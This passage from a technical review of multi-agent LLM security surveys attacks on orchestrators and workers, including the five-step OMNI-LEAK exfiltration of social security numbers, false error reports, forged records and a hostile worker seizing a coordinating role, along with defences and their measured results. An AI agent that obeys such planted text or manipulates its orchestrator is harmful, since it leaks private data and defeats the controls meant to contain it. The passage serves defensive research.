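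Assuming that the orchestrator is intact is therefore much weaker than assuming that it chooses workers fairly. A fair choice also requires that the workers' descriptions be accurate enough to choose from and that the orchestrator ignore irrelevant text and labels. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that an agent may seem to choose rationally from information that an attacker has already altered, so an unfair choice can be hard to notice.

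### Defending the description or the authority

DescGuard and SecCard act on the description, as do the defences in *ToolTweak*, which paraphrase descriptions or filter out unnatural text. A digital signature also protects the description, but a provider can sign a misleading card.

Mittal proposes adding evidence of performance to agents' descriptions. Providers would publish reproducible test results, callers would set trial tasks with known answers, and a shared record would track agents' past performance. Providers lose their incentive to overclaim once $c > g$, where $g$ is what a provider gains from a false claim and $c$ is the cost of sustaining that claim through tests and repeated use. This addresses the weakness that DescGuard does not fix, but a provider can replace the model behind an agent after the tests, so the evidence has to expire.

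*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* compares two defences that deal with labels and one that deals with authority. The first hides the labels, and the second keeps them but proves that they are genuine. The third leaves the labels alone and blocks each change to the files until a worker has made a fresh, read-only check. The researchers tested all three with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator. The table shows the average harm at the end of a run, on a scale from 0 to 100.

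| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove labels genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels genuine increased harm in all three programs. The paper attributes this to the proof making a label more convincing, even though a worker with a genuine label can still give dangerous advice. The researchers conclude that hiding labels helps most consistently. Hiding them improved 20 of 24 measurements, including how often the orchestrator recognised a risk, but reduced final harm only in OpenClaw.

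Checking before each change limits authority directly, so it can work even when the orchestrator has chosen the wrong worker. In OpenCode, these checks improved six of the eight measures but raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. In OpenClaw, they made six of the eight measures worse. Safer responses from other workers reached the orchestrator in only 20% of OpenClaw tasks, so the orchestrator had little evidence to act on.

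Timing matters for any defence of this kind. In OpenCode runs where the orchestrator consulted all four workers and received evidence against one of them, the risk still spread in 13% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 57% when it did so afterwards. Once a worker had completed a dangerous action, the damage remained at the end in 96% of cases.

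## How workers' reports turn an honest orchestrator

A misleading description takes effect before a task begins, but a worker can also mislead the orchestrator every time it reports back. Reports are harder to ignore because the orchestrator's job is to act on them. If the database agent reports that a query failed, the orchestrator should try something else, so an attacker who can influence that report can influence what the orchestrator does next.

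### False error reports

The idea goes back to Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They planted text that looked like an error message in material a worker would read. The worker included the supposed error in its report, and the orchestrator, trying to get past it, called an agent or function it had no good reason to use. In the worst cases, the system ran the attacker's code on the user's device.

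Triedman and colleagues demonstrated this attack on several multi-agent toolkits that were new at the time. It worked even when the individual agents resisted direct prompt injection. The researchers call the mechanism laundering. The request starts in a stranger's file but reaches the orchestrator as a report from one of its own workers.

Some defences use an LLM to check whether each call to an agent is relevant to the user's goal. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) got past such checks, even when advanced models performed them, in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*. They argue that safety and usefulness conflict in these defences. Fixing an error is usually relevant to the user's goal, so an orchestrator that recovers well from unexpected errors is also easier to redirect with a false error report.

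### From a department name to an outgoing email

Naik and colleagues built an attack called OMNI-LEAK against the personnel assistant. The attacker wants the social security numbers in the private table but isn't authorized to open it. They can get text into the public table, perhaps as a junior employee who is allowed to add entries. The attack has five steps.

1. The attacker enters instructions as a department name in the public table.
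2. A personnel manager with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted entry while looking for the answer.
3. The database agent obeys the entry and retrieves the social security numbers from the private table.
4. It reports the numbers to the orchestrator, along with a request to email them to a certain address. The orchestrator tells the email agent to do so.
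5. The email agent sends the numbers to the attacker.

The orchestrator never opened either table. It was honest until the fourth step, when it added a subtask the manager hadn't asked for and gave the email agent data the manager's question didn't require.

### Why access control did not stop it

Because of the access control on the private table, an attacker without the necessary privileges could not get the numbers by asking the assistant directly, however cleverly they worded the request.

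OMNI-LEAK gets around the access check by taking effect when someone with access uses the assistant. When the personnel manager asks a question, the database agent may legitimately open the private table, so the check passes. The check covers who is using the assistant, but not why the agent is running a particular query or where the results go afterwards. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has authority into using it for them.

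### Which models leaked

Naik and colleagues wrote ten planted entries. In some they claimed that the request could not proceed until the numbers had been sent, in some they cited company policy, in some they prescribed a format for the reply, and in one they combined all three. They wrote one version of each entry for an attacker who knew the structure of the database and another for one who didn't. They tested every version with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, running each combination ten times, for a total of $10 \times 2 \times 5 \times 3 \times 10 = 3{,}000$ runs per model. They counted a run as a leak only if the right numbers reached the right address.

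The table shows the average number of questions per leak when one model ran all the agents. The ranges cover the three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the database structure | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

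The paper's appendix gives higher figures for two of these entries, but its breakdown by type of attack supports the ones here.

Hiding the database's structure gave little protection, and the database's size made no consistent difference. Users might have noticed that something was wrong, because the planted entries also interfered with ordinary work. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without an attack but only 62–78% with one.

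Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record did not carry over to another version of the assistant, which had no email agent. There, the planted entry contained a request to put the private data in the public table instead. Although the wording was nearly identical, the attack succeeded about once in every 9 to 12 questions if the attacker knew the database structure. Naik and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training covered suspicious emails in particular, though they did not test this.

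They also ran that version without an orchestrator, so the user talked directly to the database agent. Against GPT-4.1, an attacker who didn't know the database structure needed 167 to 250 questions per success without an orchestrator and 42 to 63 with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such drop. So adding an agent between the user and the database did not reliably filter out the attack, and with some models it made success more likely.

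### A careful orchestrator and a careless worker

A company might reasonably use its most resistant model as the orchestrator and a cheaper one for the workers. Naik and colleagues tested this setup with Claude Sonnet 4, which had never leaked by email, and GPT-4.1 mini, which had leaked most often.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the workers, the assistant leaked once in every 14 to 16 questions with one version of the attacks and once in every 6 to 9 with the other. The second rate is about as bad as the rate with GPT-4.1 mini in every role. With the roles reversed, the assistant leaked once in 84 questions with the smallest database, once in 250 with the largest, and not at all in the other four conditions.

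The resistant model therefore protected the system far better as the database agent than as the orchestrator. Naik and colleagues attribute this to the weaker database agent's paraphrase of the planted instruction, which left out the signs that would have made the orchestrator suspicious. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by giving the same orchestrator the original text and the paraphrase.

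### One leak in 500 questions

Naik and colleagues warn that even a success rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that each employee asks one question a day, which makes 500 questions in five days and an expected total of one leak. The chance of at least one leak in that time is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 0.63.$$

The chance reaches 95% after about 1,500 questions, or 15 days. The attacker needs only one success, because each leak in the tests exposed every social security number in the table.

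The calculation also assumes that everyone who asks a question can access the private table and that every question brings up the planted entry. In most companies, only a few people would have that access. If five of the 100 employees did, reaching 500 suitable questions would take 100 days rather than five.

The 1 in 500 rate for the emailing assistant is also uncertain, because it comes from a single leak in 500 runs with o4-mini. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The warning is much better supported for weaker models. If 100 questions arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and meet the same two conditions, GPT-4.1 mini would leak after roughly 20 to 45 minutes.

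### Newer models and false records

All five models in the OMNI-LEAK tests are now old. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) ran OMNI-LEAK and five other benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and Muse Glimmer 30B. Their defence checks database results for planted instructions before an agent reads them, and checks messages between agents against rules the developer has written. It reduced the overall attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model. That average covers six quite different benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how well the defence works on OMNI-LEAK in particular. The defence also relies on a trusted orchestration layer, the software that carries messages between the agents.

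Newer models seem better at recognising planted instructions, but a worker's report can mislead an orchestrator without containing any. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) studied false records in 58,589 trials, some in unmodified copies of Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code, the orchestrator ran on Opus 5 and the worker on the cheaper Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the worker on GPT-5.6 Terra.

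The agents had to answer questions about 180 invented facts, such as who designed a certain treaty, by searching a folder of files. The folder held a genuine record and one or more forgeries that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line found in every genuine record. Some forgeries were notes in which a senior archivist claimed that earlier readers had misread the record, and others were official-looking correction notices. The researchers also combined these with several documents that repeated the false claim.

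The table shows how many of the 180 facts each arrangement got wrong because of the forgeries. A dash marks a test that the researchers did not run.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker worker reads and answers alone | Orchestrator relies on the weaker worker | Orchestrator relies on a worker with its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
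| Claude Code, combination | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combination | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

In the first three rows, the orchestrator almost never made a mistake when it read the files itself, but it often did when it relied on a weaker worker. A worker running on the orchestrator's own model did almost no harm, so delegation alone was not the cause. The paper's title overstates the result, though, because the orchestrator did catch some of the worker's errors. With the combination of forgeries in Claude Code, the two agents together made 75 errors, compared with 136 for the worker alone.

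The workers' reports, which Wang and Mannby could read in Claude Code, help to explain the errors. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing reference line every time. The weaker worker's report mentioned it for only 96 of the 180 facts. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the report left out this warning, and in 21 of the 96 where it included it. This association doesn't prove that the missing warnings caused the errors. With the archivist's note, the error rate showed no statistically significant difference between reports with and without the warning.

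An orchestrator that accurately passes on a false report has been misled but has not broken any of the six duties. In the 21 cases where the report contained the warning, however, the orchestrator ignored part of the report in its answer, which breaks the duty to combine results faithfully.

Whether models accepted a false claim also depended on how it arrived. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 consistently rejected a false claim when it came as a message from another agent of equal rank, but accepted the same claim when it came as a worker's result. The difference was smaller in a stricter comparison that used word-for-word identical reports. Models accepted the false report in 102 of 120 trials when it was a worker's result and in 18 of 39 when it was a message from a peer.

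In another simulation, an attacker talked a worker into a false answer, which the worker then reported to one of five stronger models. These models repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. When they also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials, so the earlier errors came from missing evidence rather than poor judgement.

The main experiment put the orchestrator at an unusual disadvantage by making it rely on its worker. In Claude Code the researchers removed the orchestrator's tools for opening files, and in Codex they told it to delegate. In ordinary use, an orchestrator could often check a file itself. The attack also failed in a code repository, where a single text search can check a claim. Explicit instructions planted in the files failed in every test, which suggests that a model's resistance to prompt injection does not predict how it handles a false record.

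### A worker that asks for a bigger role

Besides giving the orchestrator false records about the world, a worker can use its reports to change what the orchestrator believes about the worker itself. *The Show-Up Attack* by Zhang and colleagues considers a phone assistant that coordinates agents from many app companies. A delivery company might want its agent to take part in payments or messages too, to collect data or keep the user's attention.

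The researchers simulated an orchestrator with nine workers and 188 tasks, and decided which workers each task needed. In each session, a hostile worker received one task within its role and used it to ask for a wider role. Two to four unrelated tasks followed. The attack succeeded if the orchestrator gave the hostile worker any part in them, even just by asking for its advice or approval. The table gives the success rates for three of the six models tested, with the same model running every agent.

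| What the hostile worker does | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a wider role without evidence | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Forges records of earlier tasks | 85% | 99% | 53% |
| Claims that later requests belong to its unfinished task | 85% | 96% | 26% |
| Persuades honest workers to recommend it | 87% | 97% | 35% |
| Has accomplices refuse any work that does not come through it | 64% | 19% | 1% |
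| Cites a web page that the attacker controls | 66% | 79% | 35% |

Evidence made a large difference to some models. Gemini 3.6 Flash mostly ignored a bare claim but almost always accepted forged records. Recommendations from honest workers swayed all six models more than pressure from accomplices did. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than DeepSeek V4 Flash but was much easier to persuade, so choosing a more capable orchestrator would not have solved the problem.

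In many successful attacks, the orchestrator handed the hostile worker the whole task. The worker passed it to the right specialist, collected the result and reported back. This in effect made the worker a second orchestrator, with access to information that its own job did not require. The user might not notice, because the task usually still got done. Attacks barely changed the share of tasks completed with Gemini 3.6 Flash, but reduced it by 17 to 26 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol.

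The effect can continue after the attack stops. In one sequence of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8 Flash, the hostile worker made its last attempt during task 63. The system had saved the worker's claims to memory, and the worker's share of recent unrelated tasks kept rising, reaching about 67% near task 80 before declining. This is a single example, but it shows that later honest reports do not necessarily restore a fair choice of workers.

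The researchers told the orchestrator not to accept claims of authority from other agents. This reduced the success rate of bare claims against GPT-5.6 Sol from 83% to 26%, but it did little against forged tasks and made the model more likely to accept the web page. When honest workers had recommended the hostile worker, making all assignments go through the orchestrator prevented the hostile worker from taking over coordination, but the orchestrator still consulted it in more than 85% of cases. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either.

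These rates come from a simulation in which an LLM judged whether the hostile worker had influenced the orchestrator, so they don't measure how common the problem is in real products. The finding that a single report can change who takes part in later tasks is still fairly robust, since it appeared with every model tested, though at very different rates.

### Accepting a result without checking it

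An orchestrator could catch many of these problems by comparing a worker's report with other evidence. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* examines how often agents fail to do so, starting with records of 147 runs in which nobody attacked the system. In 78 of them, it found what it describes as accepting one worker's result without confirmation.

This count probably overstates how often orchestrators trust a single worker. Some of the records came from a single agent with no workers. The paper's example of the pattern is the run in which the orchestrator planned four searches and then answered from memory, which was careless but didn't involve trusting a worker.

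The researchers then attacked a system of ten agents in 1,080 runs, with all ten running on the same model (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5). In one of the four attacks, they inserted false plans and false approvals from the agents that review the work. The orchestrator accepted these without checking in 79% to 83% of runs, depending on the model. False signals that the task was already complete worked slightly more often, in 81% to 86% of runs. The system recovered in at most 22% of runs for any attack and model, even though four of the ten agents were there to review, summarise or validate the others' work.

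The paper concludes that an attack's success depends on how the agents are connected and not on the model, because the three models had similar results. Its formula for the probability of success has no term for the model, but this assumes the conclusion and doesn't prove it. The OMNI-LEAK results suggest that the model does matter. When one model was replaced with another and the connections stayed the same, the assistant went from leaking once every few questions to not leaking at all. A more cautious conclusion is that a better model helps resist some attacks, but an orchestrator that can't check a report remains vulnerable whichever model it runs on.

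### Whether distance protects the orchestrator

One argument for assuming an honest orchestrator was that it reads less outside material than its workers do. This distance from the attacker does offer some protection. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried two known attacks on single agents and on three multi-agent systems. The attacks succeeded against the single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts and never against the multi-agent systems. In one case, a malicious pop-up fooled the worker that browsed the web, but the harmful command went no further. However, the comparison favours the multi-agent systems, because an attack on them counted as a success only if it caused serious harm, such as deleting a file, while a click on the pop-up could count as a success against a single agent.

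The protection largely disappeared when the researchers designed an attack to travel between agents. They first asked the system harmless-looking questions whose answers revealed its agents and their connections. They then planted text on a web page, phrased as an ordinary subtask. In their main example, the browsing agent passed the text to a supervisor, which passed it to a planner, which had another agent delete a file. Such attacks succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts.

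Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, also found that distance helps only partly. They tested 14 types of attack on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Eight of these types targeted only the orchestrator. Attacks on its coordination, such as making it send work to the wrong agent, succeeded in 24% to 32% of attempts. Attacks on workers through documents and other outside data succeeded in 38% to 48%. These are the highest rates among three models from 2024, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two kinds of attack.

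One of their defences attaches a digital signature to every message between agents, and they report that it reduced the success rate of attacks through such messages from 31% to 2.8%. It probably wouldn't stop OMNI-LEAK, because the report in that attack comes from the database agent itself, which would sign it as usual.

The weakness in the argument from lower exposure is that keeping an orchestrator away from outside material filters out warning signs as well as attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 5 were both good at spotting planted text when they read it themselves, but much worse when they relied on a weaker model's summary. Reading less outside material can therefore make an orchestrator that acts on free-text reports easier to mislead.

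Defenders of the argument can reply that careless workers are at fault, not the distance. The tests by Wang and Mannby support this reply, because the errors almost vanished when the worker ran on the same model as the orchestrator. Checking the source also prevented errors. In a smaller test in Claude Code, the orchestrator got 15 of 40 facts wrong when it relied on the weaker worker, one when the researchers warned that the files might be unreliable, and none when they told it to read the record itself.

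This is a good reply for systems whose developers follow that advice, but the advice has drawbacks. Workers as capable as the orchestrator cost more. An orchestrator that opens the sources loses the low exposure that was supposed to protect it and fills its context with the material that the workers were there to keep out. Limiting what a report can make the orchestrator do would avoid some of these problems. Better workers and source checks also do little against a forgery that would fool the orchestrator directly, such as the correction notice that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted for 172 of the 180 facts when it read the files itself.

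## Limiting what the orchestrator is able to do

Separate, simpler software can limit the damage from an orchestrator that goes wrong by deciding which of its proposed actions happen. Better workers and source checks only make the orchestrator less likely to go wrong. The software can restrict the permissions the orchestrator grants, the changes it makes to its plan, or the individual actions that reach the outside world.

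### Permissions that can only shrink

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose security protocols for agents that delegate work to each other. Each agent has a signed identity card that lists the largest set of permissions it may ever use. When an orchestrator with permissions $S_{\text{parent}}$ creates a worker with permissions $S_{\text{child}}$, a trusted program called the kernel checks that

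$$S_{\text{child}} \subseteq S_{\text{parent}}.$$

The worker gets no permission that the orchestrator lacks. The kernel also limits the length of the delegation chain, so workers cannot keep creating workers of their own. A worker's card expires no later than its parent's, and revoking the parent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants.

Suppose the personnel assistant can be given four permissions: reading the public table, reading the private table, emailing colleagues and emailing outsiders. When a personnel manager uses the assistant, the company gives its orchestrator every permission except emailing outsiders, on a card that expires when the session ends. The manager asks the assistant to tell payroll which department Mark is in.

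| What the orchestrator requests | Kernel's response | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Let the database agent read the public table | Allows it | Yes |
| Let the email agent write to colleagues | Allows it | Yes |
| Let the email agent write to outsiders | Refuses | No |
| Let the database agent read the private table | Allows it | No |
| Let the email agent keep working for a week | Cuts it to the session | No |

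The rule keeps the social security numbers from going to an outside address. But a rogue orchestrator can still have the database agent open the private table and the email agent send the numbers to a colleague who has no right to them. The orchestrator legitimately holds every permission involved, so the kernel detects no violation.

The subset rule sets an upper limit on permissions, whereas the duty of limited delegation requires giving each subtask only the permissions it needs. An upper limit protects the private table during this task only if someone other than the orchestrator sets it for this request, for example by allowing only access to the public table and emails to colleagues.

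The rule also has the side effect of making the card of the personnel assistant's orchestrator the most powerful in the system, even though the orchestrator cannot open a table or send an email itself. The card has to list every permission that any worker will need. A developer can avoid this by fixing each worker's permissions in advance, but then the orchestrator cannot tailor workers to a task.

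Zou and colleagues let the attacker control an agent's software and LLM, so their threat model covers a hostile orchestrator. They assume the kernel and the registry that signs the cards are honest. They present a design but no benchmarks, and leave detailed proofs to later papers.

### Fixing the plan in advance

To control the order and purpose of actions, which permissions do not determine, a developer can make the orchestrator commit to a plan before any agent reads outside data. CaMeL, a defence for single agents, does this with two LLMs. One sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program. The other processes untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Planted text can change a value in the program or affect which existing branch runs, but it cannot add a step.

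Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave every agent in an orchestrated system this protection and found that the system as a whole was still vulnerable. In their example, a user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

The planted instruction did not change the orchestrator's program or the database agent's. But the orchestrator's program put the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planning LLM treated the whole message as a request from its user. The LLM wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another.

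They also prove that protecting each agent separately is not enough in general. If a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will make one agent read that data and include it in another agent's instructions, so that the second agent's plan depends on it. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough for some request to produce any such sequence of calls.

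Multi-CaMeL splits each message to a worker into an instruction and a set of named values. The worker's planning LLM reads the instruction but not the values, though its program can fetch and use them. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, with 949 attack attempts on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence.

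Fixed plans make agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL separately in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for those two models. Most failures occurred because the agents needed a step that they could identify only after reading some data. In other failures, a worker could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the orchestrator's program continued anyway.

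A fixed plan protects an orchestrator from text that arrives after it writes the plan. It protects much less against an orchestrator that is dishonest from the start, because that orchestrator can put the attacker's email in the original program. CaMeL can also apply security policies to individual tool calls, and such a policy might block the email, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without these policies.

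### Changing the plan within limits

ControlValve, which Jha, Triedman and colleagues proposed alongside their attacks on earlier defences, leaves the orchestrator some choice during the work. Before the work begins, ControlValve derives two checks from the user's task: a grammar that specifies which agents may follow which, and a set of LLM-written rules for the instructions each agent may receive. The orchestrator can call an agent only if the call passes both checks. If a call fails either check, the system looks for another agent that the grammar permits.

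A grammar written before the task starts works poorly when the task needs an agent or a step that nobody foresaw. According to *Kaer*, a developer could make the grammar broad enough to cover every case, but it would then restrict very little. Writing a new grammar during the task would let workers' reports influence the rules meant to contain those workers.

Kaer instead restricts what a worker can report when it fails. In the previous section's attacks, a false error message led the orchestrator to take a new action. In Kaer, a worker that cannot finish must choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The LLM that revises the plan receives the reason but none of the worker's text.

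That LLM can change the plan with only seven operations. It can rerun a subtask, reword its instructions, change its permissions, give it to another worker, add a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier results a subtask receives. Completed subtasks stay as they are. The system then accepts the new plan only if it meets four conditions:

- each worker offers the capabilities that the plan gives it;
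- the user has authorised those capabilities for this task;
- each worker's output goes only to agents that the company allows to receive it;
- a later subtask uses every output except the last.

Unlike the subset rule, the second condition sets a limit for each task. If a repair needs something beyond that limit, the system has to ask the user.

Kaer's developers built a benchmark of 14 tasks that require a change of plan, such as extracting data from invoices when the usual document reader is broken. They combined these with 14 attacks by a malicious file-reading worker, for 820 attack attempts per system and model. They also ran each system 70 times with honest workers. They used Magentic-One, Microsoft's orchestrated system, as the undefended comparison. To isolate the effect of the fixed reasons, they tested a version of Kaer in which workers explained failures in their own words.

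| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks succeeded | Tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Terra: attacks succeeded | Tasks completed | DeepSeek V4 Pro: attacks succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 65% | 91% | 52% | 79% | 50% | 84% |
| ControlValve | 30% | 54% | 20% | 34% | 21% | 54% |
| Kaer with free-text failures | 24% | 74% | 24% | 60% | 28% | 51% |
| Kaer | 8% | 64% | 12% | 66% | 20% | 41% |

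With the two GPT models, Kaer was clearly safer than ControlValve and completed more tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was barely safer and completed fewer. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed far fewer tasks than Magentic-One, often because the planning LLM needed a detail that the fixed reasons cannot express, such as the location of a missing file.

The two defences also failed in different ways. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an attack meant to make the orchestrator skip a necessary worker succeeded in 80% of attempts against ControlValve and in none against Kaer. ControlValve's rules check the calls that an orchestrator makes but not those it leaves out. ControlValve was better at stopping workers from running malicious scripts, with attacks succeeding in at most 1% of attempts, compared with 6% to 7% for Kaer.

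In another case of boundary laundering, those scripts got past Kaer because a malicious worker could report success and put the instruction in its output. The system passed the output to the next worker, which obeyed the instruction. The developers added an LLM that checks successful outputs and can only accept them or choose a reason from the fixed list. When the malicious worker always claimed success, the check reduced the attack success rate from about 13% to 3% with both GPT models.

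An attacker who knows the design can still exploit the list. A worker that repeatedly reports a missing input may get the planning LLM to give it other workers' results, but only those that company policy allows it to see.

Kaer's main weakness here is that its threat model treats both the planning LLM and the program that carries out its plans as trusted. Together they do an orchestrator's job, so the experiments measure how well Kaer prevents workers from misleading an orchestrator, not how well it contains a dishonest one. If the checking code is intact, the four conditions would still stop a dishonest planning LLM from using a forbidden capability, but they would not stop it from leaving "quiet" out of a hotel search.

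### A gateway that checks each action

SecureClaw assumes a stronger attacker who can control the entire runtime, the environment in which the LLMs plan and call tools. In the personnel assistant, that would include the orchestrator and both workers. Outside the runtime are four trusted components, a gateway, a data store, a policy engine and an executor.

Suppose the manager is entitled to send Mark's social security number to payroll and asks the assistant to do so.

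1. The gateway reads the number, puts it in the data store and gives the orchestrator a reference such as SSN_42, with a short summary of the record.
2. The orchestrator proposes an email to payroll that contains SSN_42.
3. The gateway adds the identity of the manager and the session, writes the complete request in a standard form and computes a fingerprint of it. The policy engine approves or refuses that exact request.
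4. The executor, the only program with access to the email service, recomputes the fingerprint. It also checks that the approval is recent and unused. Only then does it replace SSN_42 with the number and send the email.

If $\rho$ is the complete request, $\text{Canon}(\rho)$ its standard form and $k$ a key that the runtime never sees, the fingerprint is

$$h = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k, \text{Canon}(\rho)).$$

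HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that produces a short code from a key and a text. Any change to the text, such as a new recipient, gives a different code, so the old approval no longer matches. The references also protect against an "honest but curious" orchestrator, because the number never enters its context.

*SecureClaw* has three main theorems, which cover actions, hidden data and summaries. The theorem about actions shows that a runtime can carry out an unapproved request, alter an approved one or reuse an approval only by forging an authentication code or finding two requests with the same fingerprint, both of which are practically impossible. This holds only if every route to the outside world goes through the executor and the standard form includes every detail that affects the action.

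The theorem about hidden data covers a version without summaries, in which the runtime can get information about a protected value only by guessing a valid reference. With 128-bit references and $N$ of them in use, the probability that $q$ guesses succeed is at most about $qN/2^{128}$. For a billion guesses and a million references, that is roughly $3 \times 10^{-24}$.

The tested version provides summaries because the LLMs need some information to plan with. The third theorem shows that the resulting leak is limited by how much the summaries of different secrets differ. To measure this, the researchers made 122 pairs of records that differed in one sensitive detail. The summaries differed for 35 of the pairs. The summaries concealed email addresses and account numbers but revealed differences in the first 512 characters of a free-text field. An instruction planted as a department name could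 therefore still reach the orchestrator unless the gateway's filters recognised and removed it.

The main tests used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

| Test | Attempts | Success or leak rate without a defence | With SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 629 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Agent Security Bench (injected instructions) | 2,000 | 92% | 0% |
| AgentLeak (private data reaches the final answer, another agent or shared memory) | 496 | 94% | 3.2% |

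SecureClaw also stopped every attack in Agent Security Bench with four other models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Without SecureClaw, 65% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded. When there was no attack, SecureClaw completed 61% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 70% for the undefended system. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all the AgentDojo attacks but completed only 30% of the tasks.

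A smaller test is more relevant to a dishonest orchestrator because it did not depend on whether an LLM fell for planted text. The researchers acted as a hostile runtime and tried 25 ways to get around the executor, such as changing a recipient after approval or reusing an old approval. The executor refused all 25 and accepted four legitimate requests.

SecureClaw's protection of data depends on the company marking the right fields as sensitive. When the researchers deliberately left about 1% of sensitive fields unmarked, protected data leaked in 3.6% of attacks, and when they left 20% unmarked, it leaked in 17%. Marking up to 20% of harmless fields as sensitive caused no leaks and barely affected the share of tasks completed, so a company should mark any field it is unsure about.

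The paper also sets out what happens if the attacker controls one of the trusted parts.

| Part under the attacker's control | What fails |
|---|---|
| Runtime, including the orchestrator | Neither main guarantee, but the attacker can use the summaries and any action that the policy allows |
| Gateway | Secrecy of the data, and possibly the meaning of approvals, because the gateway describes each request to the policy engine |
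| Data store | Secrecy of the data, and possibly the link between a reference and the right value |
| Policy engine | Control of actions, because it can approve forbidden requests, and the secrecy of whatever it receives |
| Executor | All control of actions, and the secrecy of data that it needs to carry them out |

An optional version splits the policy engine between two servers so that neither sees the whole request. This protects privacy if both servers follow the protocol and do not share information, but a single dishonest server can still corrupt a decision.

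### Coordination by ordinary code

SecureClaw leaves an LLM in charge of planning, but a developer can also remove the LLM from coordination altogether. Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design record for a system that coordinates coding agents, explains why the system's scheduler is ordinary Python code. In an earlier project, an LLM manager was supposed to keep the other agents supplied with work, but it regularly stopped and left them idle. Better prompts did not fix this. The new scheduler makes the same decision given the same inputs, so its developers can reproduce an error and write a test for it.

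Bernstein's reasons are reliability and cost, but the choice also has a security benefit. A worker can't persuade such a scheduler with a well-written report, because the scheduler doesn't interpret prose. It applies rules to the state of each task, and a separate program checks concrete signs of completion, such as whether a file exists and the tests pass. The scheduler also has no aims of its own and no LLM weights that could contain a backdoor.

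This design is less flexible because the scheduler cannot recognise that a task is ambiguous or that the plan was wrong. Somebody still has to write the plan. In Bernstein, a user can supply it as a file. Otherwise, an LLM writes it once at the start, and the user can inspect and correct it. Faithful planning then partly depends on an LLM, but a written plan for one project is easier to review than hundreds of separate decisions. Users and agents can also add tasks while the system is running. If workers can do this without approval, a misled worker can again change what the system does.

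Removing the LLM from the centre does not protect the workers either. In the example with the job applicants, the orchestrator's program stayed the same and the notification agent still obeyed the planted text. A scheduler that copies the database agent's reply into the email agent's instructions would cause the same problem.

Ordinary code is probably the best choice for a company that mostly needs the same few workflows, such as looking up a department and emailing it to payroll. It is much less suitable for an assistant that has to handle whatever staff ask.

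### Whether trust has only moved

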